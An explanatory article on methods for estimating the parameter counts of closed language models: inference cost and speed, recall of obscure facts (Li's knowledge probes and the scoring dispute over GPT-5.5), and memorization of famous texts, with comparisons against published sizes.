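Running a trained model is called inference, so this older method is known as inference economics. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer for a larger model. Suppose a chip reads 5 TB per second, rents for $3 an hour and holds a dense model with 100 billion parameters at 8 bits each. The parameters take up 100 GB, so the chip can read them 50 times a second and give each user at most 50 tokens per second. Each read can serve many users at once, so with 20 users the chip produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, at about $0.83 per million. A model twice the size would need twice the time or twice the chips, so each token would cost about twice as much.

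A company can also make a model faster by serving fewer users per chip, which raises the cost per token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates this trade-off for a known model on a known chip, including the limits set by arithmetic, memory and the network between chips. Estimating the size of a closed model means running such a calculation in reverse to find a size that fits the observed speed and price.

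Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, did this with an earlier internal model at Epoch AI. He calculated the cost of serving GPT-4, which he assumed had 1.8 trillion parameters, and scaled-down copies of it on Nvidia's H200 chips.

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens | Estimated total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion |
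| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 | not given |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 | 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | 400 billion |

GPT-4o's speed and price were consistent with a version of GPT-4 about an eighth the size. The figure for Claude is more of a guess, because Anthropic might have broken even at Claude's speed and price with a model as large as GPT-4 if its setup was very well tuned. Erdil chose a lower figure because he assumed that Anthropic charged a large markup, and because Claude hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context.

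He concluded that frontier models had shrunk by close to a factor of ten since GPT-4, whereas the earlier trend would have taken them to nearly 10 trillion parameters. Demand had grown so quickly after ChatGPT that the cost of running a model mattered more, which favoured smaller models. Reasoning models made this cost matter even more, since they generate many tokens that the user never sees.

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. At least one developer's models fit that forecast. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, Musk told investors that his company's Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4.

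Erdil warned that his figure for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. Outsiders don't know the markup, the chips, the number of users per chip or how heavily the company has rounded the parameters. The method also assumed that GPT-4o was a scaled-down GPT-4. If GPT-4o activated a smaller share of its parameters than GPT-4 did, its total could be larger at the same speed and price. Timing can reveal more than average speed. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the delay before the first token to estimate parameter counts to within 53% for open models above 3 billion parameters.

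### Questions that only a large model can answer

Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI wanted an estimate that didn't depend on hardware or prices. In April 2026 he posted the first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which tests how many obscure facts a model knows. Better training can teach a small model to reason, but a model can't work out the year a particular museum opened by reasoning. It has to store the year, which takes around 9 bits if there are about 500 plausible years.

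The test has 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote about 400 of them, and most of these were easy, since a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. For harder questions, Li took 557 facts from the database Wikidata, such as when a university or bridge opened. Another 345 questions name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

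Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six landmark models. Five were open models, with 0.5 billion, 7.6 billion, 32 billion, 235 billion and about 1 trillion parameters, and the sixth was Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the 235-billion model answered a question correctly and the 32-billion model didn't, the question went into the fourth tier. Questions that all six got wrong went into the seventh. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one didn't, which usually meant the question was ambiguous. Each landmark does well on its own tier by design. This contributed to the first version's estimate of 41 trillion parameters for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the revised paper gives no estimate for it.

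Another model marks the answers, and a model's score is the average of its seven tier scores. The easy tiers separate small models from one another and the hard ones separate large models, so the average rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of size. In the revised paper, the fit to open models is

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242

where 0.242 is the constant implied by Li's published estimates. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Solving for its size gives (0.826 − 0.242)/0.159 = 3.67, and 10^3.67 is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion parameters.

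Solving the formula this way magnifies small errors in the score. Ten times as many parameters add only 15.9 percentage points, so each extra point multiplies the estimated size by 10^(0.01/0.159), or about 1.16, and just under five extra points double it.

Li fitted the line to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and it explained 91% of the variation in their scores (R² = 0.910). When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction from the estimate, a tenfold range. The high R² comes partly from including models that differ in size by a factor of more than 10,000. The method is weaker at detecting the much smaller differences that matter when comparing frontier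 models.

For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41%, which is consistent with the storage experiments. Two outside researchers, Sturgeon and Chan, checked the first version and found that R² overstated the advantage of total parameters. Most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R². When they compared prediction errors, predictions from active parameters were only about 13% worse (off by a factor of 1.69 against 1.49).

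The method also assumes that a given fact appears about as often in one model's training data as in another's. Li found that citations and a related measure of influence explained only about 35% of the variation in which researchers the models recognised. The models recognised researchers who had a widely used piece of software or their own Wikipedia page at least 86% of the time, however few citations those researchers had. Recognition seems to depend on how often ordinary web text repeats a fact. A developer that trained on more academic databases could therefore make its model look larger without adding parameters.

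### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 had 5.3 trillion. These figures spread quickly online. Sturgeon and Chan reran Li's code and found two problems.

The first was in the scoring. A model got one point for a correct answer, zero for declining and minus one for a wrong answer. For example, a small model that got 10 of the 200 questions in a hard tier right, declined 40 and got 150 wrong should score −70% for the tier, but the code would record zero, although the paper stated that negative scores were not set to zero. Small models guess more often, so this floor raised their scores most. As a result, scores rose more slowly with size, and each additional point implied about 17% more parameters instead of 9%.

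They also flagged 131 of the questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about researchers who share a name with someone else in the field. Others had no single right answer. Oxford, for example, got its royal charter in 1248, but there is evidence of teaching there in 1096.

After removing the floor and the bad questions, Sturgeon and Chan estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They warned against treating 1.5 trillion as the answer. They thought the drop showed how much the estimates depended on choices the paper had barely discussed.

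One reader objected that any scoring rule is arbitrary and that removing the floor made the method worse at predicting the sizes of models that are already known. The fit did get worse, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815 and the interval widening from 3 times either way to 5.7. But a closed frontier model is at the top of the range, so the fit for large models matters more than the fit for tiny ones. Sturgeon and Chan listed four large open models:

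| Model | Published size | First version | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 113 billion | 145 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 680 billion |

The corrected estimates are closer for three of the four. The sample is small and two of these models were landmarks, but the results give no reason to prefer the floor for estimating large models' sizes. Sturgeon and Chan also tried a smaller penalty for wrong answers. It fitted the open models better than the original rule (R² = 0.925) but gave sizes for closed models that they thought were much too low. Fit alone therefore isn't enough to decide which rule to use.

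Li accepted the criticism. He explained that his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that no one had reviewed them before he posted the paper. He then published estimates under several scoring rules, all fitted to the same 89 open models:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R² | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no effect | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
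| Half a point | yes | 0.920 | 8.3 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Half a point | no | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| One point | yes | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| One point | no | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion |

The 9.7 trillion figure was for GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 comes out more than four times as large as Opus 4.7 under the first rule and the same size under the last. The ranking of closed models is more robust than the ratios between them, though even the ranking depends on the scoring. Li concluded that his method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

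The revised paper drops the penalty, which makes the floor irrelevant, and gives every estimate an interval. It estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, down from 7.6 trillion under the same rule a few months earlier. Removing 89 flawed questions changed the frontier estimates by less than 5%, so other changes, perhaps in the calibration models or the wording of the questions, must explain most of the drop. An interval calculated from a single version of the test doesn't include the uncertainty from such changes.

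### Models that decline to answer

If wrong answers carry no penalty, declining to answer scores the same as being wrong, so a cautious model looks smaller than one that guesses. The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.8, which the revised paper estimates at 236 billion parameters. Without extended reasoning, the estimates for Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 are 892 billion, 1.3 trillion and 538 billion. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats the later figures as lower bounds. A mild penalty for wrong answers mostly restores the expected order.

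An earlier pair of models shows how large the effect can be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. From these scores, the formula gives estimates of about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. In the fifth tier, 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15% of the questions, while Sonnet 4 declined 85%. Anthropic could have made Sonnet 4 smaller, but a 22-fold cut is hard to believe when refusals rose so much.

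OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at the other extreme, gave a wrong answer at least 98% of the time when it didn't know the right one. Its lucky guesses count as correct, which may have helped raise its estimated size to 2.2 trillion parameters, more than twice the estimate for Opus 4.5.

Wrong answers can also help show whether two models are related. Models that share parameters often make up the same false answer to an obscure question, while unrelated models almost never do. Li found that when GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong, they gave the same answer 56% of the time. Their estimated sizes are also nearly the same, as expected if OpenAI runs one network in two ways. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had no wrong answers in common out of 15, which suggests that Anthropic trained 4.7 from scratch or changed it substantially. Its size may have changed too, so refusals might not explain the whole decline.

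Extended reasoning is another problem because it can help a model recall facts without adding parameters. It raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, which the formula would convert to a 12-fold increase in estimated size.

### Estimates checked against published sizes

DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is the largest open model that Li used for calibration. The only others that reach a trillion are Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, with roughly 1 trillion each. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is three times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and nobody can check whether the fitted line is still straight there. It probably bends at some point, because a straight line would reach a perfect score at about 58 trillion parameters, and test scores tend to level off before they are perfect. If so, the formula would underestimate the size of the largest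 models.

Li's table of closed models includes some with published sizes, but he didn't use any of them to fit the line. Tencent's *Hy3 preview* lists 295 billion parameters for the model of that name, 21 billion of them active. Xiaomi lists 1.02 trillion for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) gives 753 billion for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Musk's statement about Grok 5 implies 3 trillion for Grok 3 and Grok 4.

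| Model | Published size | Li's revised estimate | 90% interval | Estimate divided by published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 preview | 295 billion | 1.4 trillion | 433 billion to 4.4 trillion | 4.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1.0 trillion | 326 billion to 3.3 trillion | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 451 billion to 4.6 trillion | 1.4 |
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 642 billion to 6.6 trillion | 0.7 |
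| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 619 billion to 6.3 trillion | 0.7 |

Four of the five sizes fall within the intervals, and the typical error is a factor of about 1.4, similar to that for the open models. The results for the two Grok models are especially encouraging because both models are larger than any in the calibration set. They aren't independent tests, though, since Musk's figures suggest the two share a base model. The formula fails for Hy3 preview, overestimating its size by a factor of nearly five, and it isn't clear why.

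Size estimates for some open models were off by similar amounts. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 3.3 were estimated to be 3.5 to 4.2 times larger than they are, which may be because their unusually long training filled more of their capacity. A high score shows that a model has stored a lot of knowledge, but a forecaster can't tell from the score alone whether the model has more parameters or uses them better.

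### Famous books instead of obscure facts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests recall of texts that appear many times in almost every model's training data. Nikolić asked models to supply the next word after excerpts of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 such texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Larger models were right more often. The paper also uses four obscure recent texts to measure how well each model guesses words it hasn't memorised.

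Testing one model takes 123,000 prompts and produces 444 accuracy figures. A standard statistical method combines them into one number, z, chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. For 19 dense open models, this formula fitted well (R² = 0.95):

parameters in billions = 41.2 × e^(0.62z)

When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. That is better than Li's result, but Nikolić's models covered a much narrower range, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and none was a mixture-of-experts model.

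For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound. The bound is either half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the tested model clearly beats, whichever is higher. It was below the true size for all 16 open models he tried, ranging from 11% to 86% of that size. For MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, the bound was only 111 billion. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't recall more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but halving was still necessary because the formula put one model with 176 billion parameters at 302 billion.

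His lower bounds for closed models are mostly too loose to help choose between the estimates for GPT-5.5's relatives. His bound for GPT-5.4 is 111 billion parameters, while Li's interval is 334 billion to 3.4 trillion. The method also has trouble giving a bound much above 405 billion, because that is the size of his largest dense model. His highest is 433 billion, for Claude Opus 4.6.

The bounds are more useful for models that often refuse to answer. Nikolić finds that Claude Sonnet 4 has at least 405 billion parameters, about eight times the 49 billion that Li's formula gives. A model has little reason to refuse a request for a line from *Alice in Wonderland*, so this supports Li's view that refusals, not size, caused the low score.

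All three methods have been applied to GPT-4o. Erdil estimated 200 billion parameters from speed and price, and Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion. GPT-4o's score of 65.4% on the knowledge probes corresponds to about 390 billion, with an interval from roughly 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. All three results are consistent with GPT-4o having at least 100 billion parameters and probably not many more than a trillion. This agreement is some evidence for that range because the methods make different errors. For example, a price cut can skew Erdil's estimate but not the knowledge score, which is instead sensitive to refusals.

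### Recall has not improved at a fixed size

Among open models of the same size, newer ones knew no more obscure facts than older ones. This result from the first version held up under every check Sturgeon and Chan tried.

To test this, Li added release dates to the fit for 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points per month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If the densing law applied to these questions, with capability per parameter doubling every 3.5 months, scores would have risen by 1.29 points per month. Sturgeon and Chan repeated the first version's analysis with adjustments for developer and model family, without the reasoning variants, without the landmarks, and with and without the floor. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points of zero.

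The data don't rule out a slow improvement. By Li's fit, an improvement of 0.13 points per month is equivalent to about 27% more parameters per year, and the top of the interval is equivalent to 84% more. The densing law implies nearly 11 times as many parameters per year.

Li overstates this result by calling it a falsification of the densing law, because Xiao and colleagues based their law mostly on tests of skill and didn't claim that it covered obscure facts. The two results are compatible if developers have become better at teaching skills to small models but not at fitting more facts into them. This explanation fits published scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning.

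| Test | Open models | R² with size | R² for the probes on the same models | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

Tests that depend more on reasoning are worse for estimating model size, because their scores rise faster without any increase in size. SimpleQA estimates size nearly as well as Li's questions do, although ten models are too few to support a firm conclusion. Li's questions also had an advantage, because he kept only those on which larger landmark models did at least as well as smaller ones.

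Forecasters who estimate size from recall therefore don't need to correct for release date, as long as developers keep training on similar text. One reader of Sturgeon and Chan's analysis doubted they would, because obscure facts have little commercial value and developers could use the capacity for synthetic data and reasoning instead. Newer models would then recall fewer of these facts than older models of the same size, and the method would underestimate their size. Li's data up to June 2026 show no such decline among open models.
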